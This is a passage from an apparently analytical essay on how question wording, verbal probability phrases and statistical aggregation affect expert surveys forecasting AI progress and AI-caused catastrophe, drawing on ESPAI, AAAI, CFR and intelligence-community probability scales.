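The version of Karger's survey that omitted the rarest examples comes closest to demonstrating this effect for AI. People who chose the lowest odds on the list may have taken the list as the range of reasonable answers and put AI at the bottom. However, the respondents were members of the public, and the list contained examples rather than answer options. For AI researchers, the effect is inferred from evidence on other subjects.

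Answer ranges lose information even when they don't influence respondents. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into broad categories like those that everyday words for likelihood suggest, which made the forecasts consistently less accurate. The loss could be far worse for rare events. A lowest option of "0% to 20%" would cover both 2% and 1 in 30 million, hiding the difference between the two XPT surveys.

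### Dividing probability among listed outcomes

When surveys ask people to divide 100% among several outcomes, answers tend to drift toward equal shares, which psychologists call partition dependence. It can happen even without a list of outcomes. In experiments from 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording produced higher probabilities. It suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not, and so a starting point of 1 in 2, while the second suggests seven days and a starting point of 1 in 7.

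An older experiment shows how much a list can affect estimates. In 1978, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems". People who saw all seven categories gave 7.8% to the last one. Another group saw a list without three of the named causes, to which the first group had given 39% in total. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%. It rose only to 14%, and the rest went to the causes still listed. Experienced garage mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

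Surveys about AI also ask respondents to divide probability among a list of options. LEAP, for instance, has asked its panel to do this for slow, moderate and rapid progress, where an equal share would be 33%. How much the number of options changes the answers remains to be tested.

ESPAI's results are at least compatible with a sizable effect. The worst of the five long-run outcomes of HLMI received a mean of 9%, against 16.2% when a question asked directly about extinction or a similar loss of power. An equal share is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second, where the only possibilities are that it happens or that it doesn't. Suppose a fraction s of respondents had no idea and gave equal shares, while everyone else gave an average of b both times:

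20s + (1 − s)b = 9

50s + (1 − s)b = 16.2

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 30s = 7.2, so s is 24% and b is about 5.5%. If about a quarter of respondents had no idea, that alone could explain the whole gap. A quarter is probably too many, and the questions also have different stated assumptions, but a smaller fraction would still explain part of the gap. AI Impacts could check by counting how many people wrote 50% for the direct question and 20% for the worst outcome.

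### Naming the ways an event could happen

Describing an event in more detail can also make it seem more likely, even when people don't have to divide up a total. In a study Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, Stanford students put the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes at 58% on average. When the researchers split up natural causes, the averages were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

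Specialists also assign more probability to possibilities in their own field when those possibilities are listed separately. Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave physicians a description of a patient with abdominal pain. One group estimated the probability of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The other group saw three more diagnoses on the list and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Partition dependence could explain this result too, since the longer list gave those possibilities four entries instead of one.

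AI researchers would therefore likely give a higher probability of catastrophe after reading about engineered viruses, automated weapons and loss of control than after reading only "future AI advances". ESPAI respondents gave higher probabilities for loss of control than for AI in general, which may be a related effect, but the loss-of-control question named only one cause. An experiment that lists the causes for half of the respondents would be a much better test.

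Percentages could make the problem worse. If a survey names ten independent ways for AI to cause extinction, and a respondent who considers each very unlikely writes 1% every time, the combined probability is almost 10%. The same person might have written 1% if the survey had asked only once.

Supplying the probability of each path can have the opposite effect. In some experiments, people who learned that each path to an outcome had a low probability then judged the outcome less likely, which researchers call the unlikelihood effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalyzed the original data and found that a small group of people with extremely low estimates accounted for much of the effect. They suspected these people had misunderstood the numbers, for example by failing to add them up. If so, a survey that lists ten paths to disaster, each with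 a 1% probability, could lead a few respondents to put the total at 1% or less.

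## What people mean by "likely" and "unlikely"

A survey can let people answer in words so that they don't have to choose between percentages and odds. They can then call something "very unlikely" without deciding whether its probability is 2% or 1 in 30 million, but the reader has to guess what number they mean.

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the Joint Chiefs agreed among themselves that the chance of success was about 30%, but told the president in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". David Gray, the general who wrote the report, expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable and approved the invasion, which failed within days. Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he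 had not insisted on figures.

### Sherman Kent's odds table

A US intelligence office ran into the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 it warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility" that year. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) recounts that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Sherman Kent, a member of the board that approved the wording, had meant 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, while the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had worked on the text together, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

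With a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, Kent set out to give the office a fixed vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence in most intelligence work could support. On the second try they started from the numbers and kept only five levels:

| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
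| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The table has no phrase for an analyst who believes the chance is 15%. Kent reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility" or "distinctly possible."

Some colleagues liked the table, others laughed, and a group that Kent called the "poets" objected that it gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up hope of printing it in every estimate. In the same period, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and its close equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

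### How researchers measure what a word means

In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 809 members of the public for a minimum, maximum and best estimate of the probability that each of seven phrases expressed. The average best estimate was 22% for "unlikely" and 75% for "likely".

Three numbers per person are also enough to draw a membership function, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a word fits each probability. If someone's minimum is a, best estimate b and maximum c, the rating for a probability p is:

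(p − a) / (b − a) when p is between a and b

(c − p) / (c − b) when p is between b and c

Outside that range the rating is zero. For example, a person who answers 10%, 25% and 40% for "unlikely" gives 25% a rating of 1, 15% a rating of one third and 45% a rating of 0. Averaging everyone's functions produces a curve for the word. The curves for "very unlikely" and "unlikely" cross at the probability that both terms fit equally well, which makes it a natural boundary between them.

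In Wintle and colleagues' main experiment, 924 people read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the writers meant. People disagreed much more about "unlikely" than about "likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". One reason may be that a positive word directs attention to why the event would happen, while a negative word leaves the alternative open. A simpler explanation may be that some people gave the chance that the event would *not* happen, and wrote 75% for "unlikely".

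Interpretations of "likely" and "unlikely" seem to vary mostly from person to person. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews that found individuals fairly consistent in how they interpret such words. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Other studies dispute this consistency, because the same person can interpret a word differently in different contexts.

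### Printing the numbers beside the words

The US intelligence agencies now have an official scale, which gives each of seven phrases a range. "Likely" means 55–80% and "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Wintle and colleagues randomly assigned their participants to four ways of seeing it, and compared the range that each person gave with the official one:

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
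|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
| Words that showed the range under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Overlap is the part the two ranges share, divided by the whole span they cover. If someone thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15%, their range shares 10 points with the official range, and together the two cover 19 points, so the overlap is 53%.

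Printing the range in the sentence helped a lot and also narrowed the spread of answers, especially for "very unlikely" and "very likely", but people's best estimates still fell outside the printed range 18% of the time. The link did little because people rarely used it. Only 47% of those who had it opened the scale, and they looked at it for about two of the eight sentences.

The words worked less well in studies of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33% and "likely" for those above 66%. When David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from its reports, the average estimates were 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", only ten points apart. In one of their experiments, 27% of answers agreed with the IPCC's scale when readers had a link to it, and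 40% did when the numbers were in the text. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that some of Budescu's participants even put the terms in the wrong order.

The IPCC's scale is partly to blame because its "likely" range extends to 100%. Anything "very likely" is therefore also "likely", which is not how people talk. Budescu's team also found that the numbers people assigned were related to their views on climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no such link with political orientation, but they asked only whether people were liberal or conservative, not what they thought about the foreign policy questions in the sentences. Someone who already considers AI dangerous may well read "unlikely" in a report on AI risk as a higher number than someone who doesn't, although nobody seems to have tested this.

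### The same word on different official scales

Several organizations have now done what Kent wanted, but they have chosen different numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets three of the scales side by side, and the table adds four others:

| Scale | "Unlikely" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Kent ("probably not" and "probable") | 20–40% | 63–87% |
| US intelligence agencies | 20–45% | 55–80% |
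| UK intelligence assessments | 25–35% | 55–75% |
| IPCC | 0–33% | 66–100% |
| EFSA | 10–33% | 66–90% |
| NATO | 10–40% | 60–90% |
| ESPAI | 10–40% | 60–90% |

An analyst who believes an event has a 15% chance should call it "unlikely" in a NATO document and "very unlikely" in an American one. The UK and EFSA ranges for "likely" overlap only from 66% to 75%.

ESPAI printed the ranges in its answer options, so respondents knew what they were choosing. One question asked whether users of AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices, and only 20% of respondents gave this better than even odds. However, the ranges varied between questions. When ESPAI asked how likely an argument for explosive AI progress was to be broadly correct, "unlikely" meant 21–40%. A respondent with 15% in mind would choose "unlikely" on the first question and "quite unlikely" on the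 second. This won't mislead readers who have the ranges, but a journalist who quotes only the words will treat the two answers as different.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used the UK scale in its January 2024 report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, which means a probability of at least 95%. It also saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had enough stored malware to train an AI model to write more. On the scale, that phrase means 40% to just under 50%, but readers could easily take it to mean 10%.

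The assessment is much better than most writing about AI risk because it gives a time horizon and defines its probability words. But it defines the event too broadly. Any increase at all would make the first judgment correct, so readers can infer little from a probability of 95% or more about how much worse cyberattacks were going to get.

### How severity changes a word's meaning

In an experiment Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert published in 2006, a doctor tells a patient that they will "possibly" develop a condition soon. Participants gave a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia. Many thought the doctor had said "possibly" to soften bad news, and those participants gave higher probabilities.

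Deafness and insomnia also differ in how common they are, which can itself affect how people interpret a probability phrase. In the 1980s Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed that people read the same phrase in a weather forecast as a higher probability for snow in December than for snow in October. In experiments published in 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner therefore varied an outcome's severity without changing how common it was. People still gave higher probabilities for the more severe version.

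Because human extinction is so severe, a reader may take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability there than in a sentence about, say, AI winning a literary prize. But human extinction has also never happened, and people take the same word to mean a lower probability when an event is rare. It is unknown which effect is stronger for extinction. Readers may also adjust for a company's motives. Those who think it is playing down the danger from its products will adjust its "unlikely" upward, while those who suspect it of advertising how powerful its products are will adjust it downward.

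### Words that point toward yes or no

"There is a chance" and "it is doubtful" can describe the same probability, but they draw attention to opposite outcomes. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed this by asking people to finish sentences. People tend to complete "there is a chance that she will pass, because" with reasons for passing, and "it is doubtful that she will pass, because" with reasons for failing.

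A phrase's direction can also change decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe a study in which people considered a medical treatment whose chance of being effective was worded as either "some possibility" or "quite uncertain." Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment with the first wording, although a separate group had assigned both phrases the same probability.

This makes 30% an especially awkward number to put into words. "A fair chance" sounded too encouraging to Kennedy, but success would have been "improbable" in Kent's table, and Kent admitted in a footnote that this word sounds much more negative than a writer who means 30% would intend. Kent thought that a writer describing an important event needed a longer sentence.

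ESPAI's median estimate for extinction was 5%, which counts as "very unlikely" on the survey's own scale. The headlines about a 5% chance could just as accurately have reported that AI researchers consider extinction very unlikely. The two versions would give most readers opposite impressions of whether researchers are worried.

### The AAAI question about scaling

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of its community. The most quoted result is that 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The report states this finding without giving a time horizon or saying what probabilities "unlikely" and "very unlikely" stand for.

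Suppose everyone in the 76% meant a probability of 30%, and the other 24% meant 70% on average. The whole group's average would be about 40%. If the 76% meant 5% and the others meant 50%, the average would be about 16%. The headline would be the same in both cases, but a government would probably plan differently for a 40% chance of AGI from existing methods than for a 16% chance.

The missing time horizon widens the range further, since "very unlikely" within ten years is a much weaker claim than "very unlikely" ever. It is also unclear how much a method can change before it stops being a "current approach".

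The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents; 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and about 20% were students. They chose which groups of questions to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI questions, not of all 475.

Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents agreed that scaling was "unlikely" to produce AGI. Adding the two answers together is valid arithmetic, but it discards the only information about how strongly people doubted it. The article also presented the result as support for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had said flatly that scaling up large language models would not produce human-level AI. A researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance of success disagrees with LeCun about as much as with an optimist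 who gives it 60%. The survey also asked about all current approaches, while LeCun was speaking only of language models.

### What an expert "expects"

Other surveys specify a date but leave the likelihood vague. In fall 2023 Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University, asked experts three questions about AGI by 2040, with answers such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely". The 231 who responded divided almost evenly on all three. The group's average estimate could still have been well below 50%. If half meant 60% and half meant 5%, the average would be 32.5%.

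The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035 and published its main findings in July 2026. It reported them as the share of experts who "expect", "anticipate" or "predict" each outcome. More than 80% expect AI governance to be fragmented, and 75% expect groups outside government to gain leverage over the state. Someone who "expects" an outcome presumably considers it more likely than not, or at least more likely than the other options listed. An expert who gives an outcome a 55% chance is therefore counted in the same group as one who gives it 99%.

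Asked who will be able to develop the most advanced AI, 46% of experts expect a few actors and 54% expect dozens of states and other groups. CFR calls this polarization and attributes it to two incompatible views of how the technology will develop. That may be right, since few experts chose an answer in between, but the same split could appear if most experts put the probability near 50% and had to lean one way. Asking each expert for a probability would distinguish these explanations, because a polarized group would give many answers near 10% and 90%.

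"Most likely" is even easier to misread. More than 70% of the experts called a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change in governance. CFR combines this with the experts' low opinion of present governance and concludes that things will get worse before they get better. But an accident can be the most likely trigger without being probable, if the other triggers are even less probable. The experts also saw an agreement between the United States and China as the most likely route to binding rules, yet CFR itself describes such an agreement as "a dim prospect".

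### The accuracy lost by using words

There is a reasonable case for using words instead of numbers. People find words easier to produce, and readers may assume that someone calculated a figure such as 62% when nobody did. The US National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided precise figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, a former intelligence official, asked in a textbook what the difference is between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

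Friedman and colleagues tested whether such differences contain information, using the large set of geopolitical forecasts that forecasters had made as percentages. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of the category it would fall into, and scored it again. Their measure was the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. These are the average increases in error:

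| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, with the ranges of the official US scale | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two, like stating "we judge that" or not | 31.4% | 562% |

A few questions with very large losses raise the superforecasters' averages, but their median loss with three categories was still 55%. The best forecasters lose most because they make many confident forecasts and are usually right. If an event has a true chance of 2%, a forecast of 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. Rounding that forecast to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest of three equal categories, more than doubles the expected score, to 0.041. If the true chance is 40%, rounding a 40% forecast to 50% makes the expected score only 4% worse. The official US scale reduces accuracy relatively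 little because it has narrow categories at both ends, 1–5% and 95–99%.

Given the 0.7% loss, seven well-chosen phrases are nearly as good as percentages for the average forecaster, provided that the reader knows the ranges and takes the midpoint. In Wintle's experiment, 41% of best estimates from people who saw only words were outside the official range, so in practice words lose more than rounding does. Friedman and colleagues could not measure this additional loss because all their forecasters answered in numbers.

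Their forecasts also had an average horizon of 76 days, so they don't show whether anyone can distinguish 60% from 70% for an event in 2045. Lowenthal's doubt may be justified for events that distant.

The low end of the scale matters most for AI catastrophe, but the evidence is mixed on whether forecasters can make meaningful distinctions there. When ordinary forecasters gave probabilities below about 14%, rounding them all to the same figure slightly improved the median score, which means much of the detail was noise. The same rounding made superforecasters' median score 32% worse. ESPAI's scale would label both XPT medians for AI-caused extinction by 2100 "very unlikely", even though the specialists' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The US scale has no phrase for a probability below 1%. Readers also tend to overestimate the probabilities that the lowest phrases stand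 for. Wintle's participants gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than its official 1–5%.

Forecasters can use words and numbers together. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit under Alan Barnes put a number after each verbal judgment, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would mistake the figures for scientific calculations. According to Barnes, they got used to it, and using numbers made them pay more attention to their judgments.

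## How analysis turns differently worded answers into one headline number

Even when everyone answers in numbers, analysts have to combine thousands of answers into one forecast. ESPAI's raw answers can't be averaged directly, because some are years and others are probabilities. Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave 2047 for HLMI.

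### Fitting a curve to three points

The fitted curves belong to the gamma family:

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years. The shape k determines whether the curve rises at once or after a delay, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that by using these curves they therefore assume the milestone will eventually arrive, even for respondents who think it may never do so.

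A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not three. The median answers for HLMI happen to be easy to fit. People who named years gave 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%, and a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

Other answers fit badly, and then the result depends on how the software measures a miss. Grace and colleagues chose the curve with the smallest squared error:

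L = Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the respondent's probability and p̂ᵢ is the curve's. Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the 2023 answers, describes a respondent who put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%. The fitted curve put it at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand. The squared error is almost the same as when the curve moves a 50% answer to 60%. In the worst 15% or so of the fits, the curve tends to match two of the points and badly miss the 10% or the 90% point.

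Adamczewski recommends a different measure, the log loss:

L = −Σ [pᵢ log p̂ᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

This formula penalizes moving 90% to 99.98% about 26 times as much as moving 50% to 60%, so the software avoids curves that make the first change. Adamczewski also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The method for fitting them is proprietary, but the fitted curves are public.

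Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, but most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones went wrong at the ends of the curve rather than at the 50% point.

Curves that closely fit a respondent's answers can still differ widely beyond the last one. A respondent who gave the median answers for FAOL would put its probability at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Two other standard curves, the Weibull and the lognormal, can both pass through the last two points and stay below 1% at 10 years. The Weibull curve reaches 50% after about 142 years and the lognormal after about 229. Differences like this had little effect on Adamczewski's combined results, but this respondent gave no opinion about anything beyond 50 years, so the 50% estimate depends on which curve is chosen.

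### Averaging the two formats

Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves' probabilities in each year, giving the two response formats equal weight. If F_Y is the average curve of the people who saw fixed years, and F_P that of the people who saw fixed probabilities, the published curve is:

F(t) = ½ F_Y(t) + ½ F_P(t)

For HLMI, F_P reaches 50% in 2040, F_Y in 2057 and the published curve in 2047. If one of the two formats is right, the published date is off by at most 10 years, whereas choosing the wrong format would put it off by 17. Weighting the two formats equally also keeps the date from moving just because more people in one survey got one format.

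Averaging the two formats removes bias only if they err by equal amounts in opposite directions. The 95% confidence interval that Grace and colleagues draw around their curve shows how much the average might change with a different sample of researchers. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the interval to about a third of its width, but the two formats' answers would still be 17 years apart.

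### Mean, median and geometric mean

Analysts could average the years given for each probability instead of the probabilities given for each year, but a few people name years so distant that the mean is no longer a useful summary. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310 years.

Averaging probabilities is safer because probabilities can't go above 100%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) sets out a mathematical guarantee that the Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the individual scores. However, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), averages tend to be too close to 50% even when each forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of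 the time.

The mean also hardly registers differences between small probabilities. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the n forecasters' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. Adamczewski compares the two rules on pairs of forecasts:

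| Two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the second pair, one forecaster gives 0.1% instead of 1%. The arithmetic mean barely moves, while the geometric mean falls by more than two thirds. The geometric mean's sensitivity is an advantage only if the forecaster who wrote 0.1% meant something different from 1%, which is doubtful for many survey respondents. It doesn't always help with other forecasters either. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combined repeated forecasts by AI systems and found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat the simple mean.

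The geometric mean of odds fails for ESPAI for a more basic reason. A single answer of 0% makes the product of the odds zero, which sets the combined forecast to 0% regardless of the other answers. A single 100% likewise sets it to 100%, and when both are present the result is undefined. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) returns 50% in such cases, but *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that this is a convention added to the rule. Many ESPAI respondents typed 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to these values that a computer can't distinguish them. With that convention, the combined forecast would be 50% in every year when some people were at 0% and others at 100%.

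Analysts can avoid this by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, for example by raising everything below 1% to 1%. But the cutoff largely determines the result. If one person answers 0% and another 10%, a cutoff of 1% gives a combined forecast of 3.2%, and a cutoff of 0.1% gives 1.0%. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean of the ESPAI curves roughly equals their geometric mean with cutoffs at 10% and 90%. It would be odd to distrust everything beyond those values in a survey that asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

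That leaves the mean and the median. The raw answers from people who gave probabilities show how far apart they can be:

| Milestone and horizon | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 25% | 10% |

For early years, a minority who expect the milestone soon raise the mean probability but hardly affect the median. For much later years, most respondents are nearly certain the milestone will have happened, and a few doubters pull the mean below the median. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, the fitted curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. A mean near 50% would describe a view that few respondents hold, and the median could jump from near 0% to near 100%, or back, if a few people changed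 their answers.

Adamczewski prefers the median, with "very low" confidence that it is an improvement, because it gives the same curve whether the analyst combines probabilities or years. Adamczewski suspects that this is a theorem but doesn't prove it. For an odd number of people with steadily rising curves, it follows because a person's probability for year t is at least p exactly when that person's curve reaches p by year t. If most people meet one condition, most people meet the other, so the two medians lie on the same curve.

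### One date for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations. More people had forecast HLMI, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight. The table compares the result with the two separate forecasts, which Adamczewski recalculated using gamma curves and means. (The recalculation puts the 50% date for FAOL at 2110 instead of the published 2116.)

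| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Every task (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation (FAOL), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

The combined forecast has an earlier 80% date than either of the other two forecasts. Pooling the two sets of answers under one rule would put the date between theirs, and the choice of curve makes little difference, so the switch from means to medians must be responsible. That switch also removes the strange date of 2843, which comes from a minority whose curves rise extremely slowly.

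Adamczewski advises against quoting any single year, and suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In the analysis, the middle half of respondents range from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The survey didn't ask anyone about 2103, so the figures for that year come from fitted curves. A reader commenting on *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post about the analysis, took the 100% to mean that some respondents had said they were certain, and doubted that such people could be experts.

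### Which date people quote

Adamczewski's main reason for combining the questions is that readers will remember only one date, usually the early one. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. If the six had each picked a date by tossing a coin, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64.

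Seven articles are a small sample, but later examples follow the same pattern. PYMNTS's headline, "AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047," gives only the HLMI date, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) uses only the HLMI dates when it describes how researchers' timelines have shortened. Sarma and colleagues also lead with 2047, but they then mention full automation as an example of how framing changes the results.

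Writers who cite the HLMI date may have chosen it for reasons other than its being more exciting. The paper's abstract gives that date first, more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, and its date has been far more stable from survey to survey. But someone who reads only the citations won't learn that another wording gave 2116.

### The case against pooling

A combined date such as 2073 can hide the same fact, because it doesn't show the 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* reproduces Adamczewski's chart of the two sets of answers, with the comment that they "are not similar".

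Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the two response formats, so anyone who objects to pooling in principle should also object to the 2047 estimate. This is only partly convincing, because the two formats are logically equivalent ways of asking about the same event, while it is debatable whether "every task" and "every occupation" are the same event. If they are different, the 2073 estimate isn't a forecast of either one, so nobody could check whether it was right.

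The result also depends on the choice of questions and weights. Without resampling, HLMI would have had 69% of the weight instead of half. Adding a third wording to the survey would change the combined date again, even if no researcher changed their mind. The pooled spread of opinion, from 1% to 60%, also mixes differences between people with differences between questions. Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable".

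Pooling is a useful summary for someone who wants a single curve. A journalist with room for only one sentence can do better by reporting that researchers' combined forecast reaches 50% in 2047 or 2116, depending on whether the question is about tasks or occupations.

### When a change is more reliable than a date

Repeated surveys can detect a change of opinion even if their question is biased. If the wording adds ten years to everyone's forecast in every survey, the difference between two surveys' dates is still correct. If the wording doubles the forecasts, a real change from 20 years to 15 will appear as a change from 40 to 30. The direction and percentage of the change are still correct, but its size in years is doubled.

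ESPAI has kept its questions almost identical for this reason, and the shift between 2022 and 2023 is good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. The dates for HLMI, FAOL and 21 of 32 narrower tasks moved earlier. Curve fitting can't explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues also found it in the raw answers of people who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI. The expected wait fell by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and only about one of those years is the time that passed between the surveys. The size of the shift is much less certain, because the dates moved by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL but by only one year on average for the narrower tasks.

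A change in who takes part can look like a change of opinion. Grace and colleagues recruited from four more publication venues in 2023, then checked whether the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two differed from the rest. Their opinions were very similar. But respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so raising their share by 20 percentage points would make a simple average about two years earlier.

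Small changes between surveys mean little, even when the questions are the same. The HLMI date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. Corrections to the code and data cleaning had moved the 2022 date by the same amount, from 2059 to 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 answers by taking the median of each gamma parameter instead of averaging the curves, they got 2058.

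Their own 2019 survey gave 2060 for a somewhat different definition of human-level AI. They also contacted the 2016 respondents again, and the combined forecast of the 49 whose answers they could match moved from 2062 to 2076. A change of sample can't explain that shift, because the same people answered both times. But the difference was not statistically significant, and 49 people are too few to show whether opinion had changed.

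Surveys with different wording can sometimes still be compared, if the change in wording could move answers in only one direction. ESPAI asked in 2016 when certain tasks would be feasible for AI, while *Forecasting AI Progress* asked when someone would achieve them and make the result public. Nobody can achieve a task before it is feasible, so the new wording should have produced later dates. Yet 13 of 18 dates moved earlier, including the 50% date for an AI-written bestseller, which moved by almost 25 years. The new wording can't explain those 13 shifts, but chance may explain some of them, because each task had an average of only 36.5 forecasts. The five dates that moved later could reflect either more pessimism or the stricter wording.

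Because the horizons move with each survey, analysts have to use the fitted curves to compare probabilities for the same calendar year. This works well when the year lies between two horizons in the questionnaire, but badly for FAOL, because its 50% date lies beyond all of them.

Changing the method of analysis can also make new survey results hard to compare with earlier ones. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code for future surveys, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites others to run their own analyses with it. If the next published date uses medians or pools the two questions, AI Impacts will have to recalculate the earlier dates in the same way. Otherwise, readers who compare the new date with 2047 could mistake the new method's effect for a change in experts' opinions.

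## Writing questions whose answers can be scored

No matter how analysts combine forecasts, they can check the result only if the question has a definite answer. They also need a scoring formula to compare forecasters. LEAP's organizers have worked harder on both than those of most AI surveys, but they misreported the answers to one of their most prominent questions.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts test a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the writer meant. "Will AI transform schools by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a transformation.

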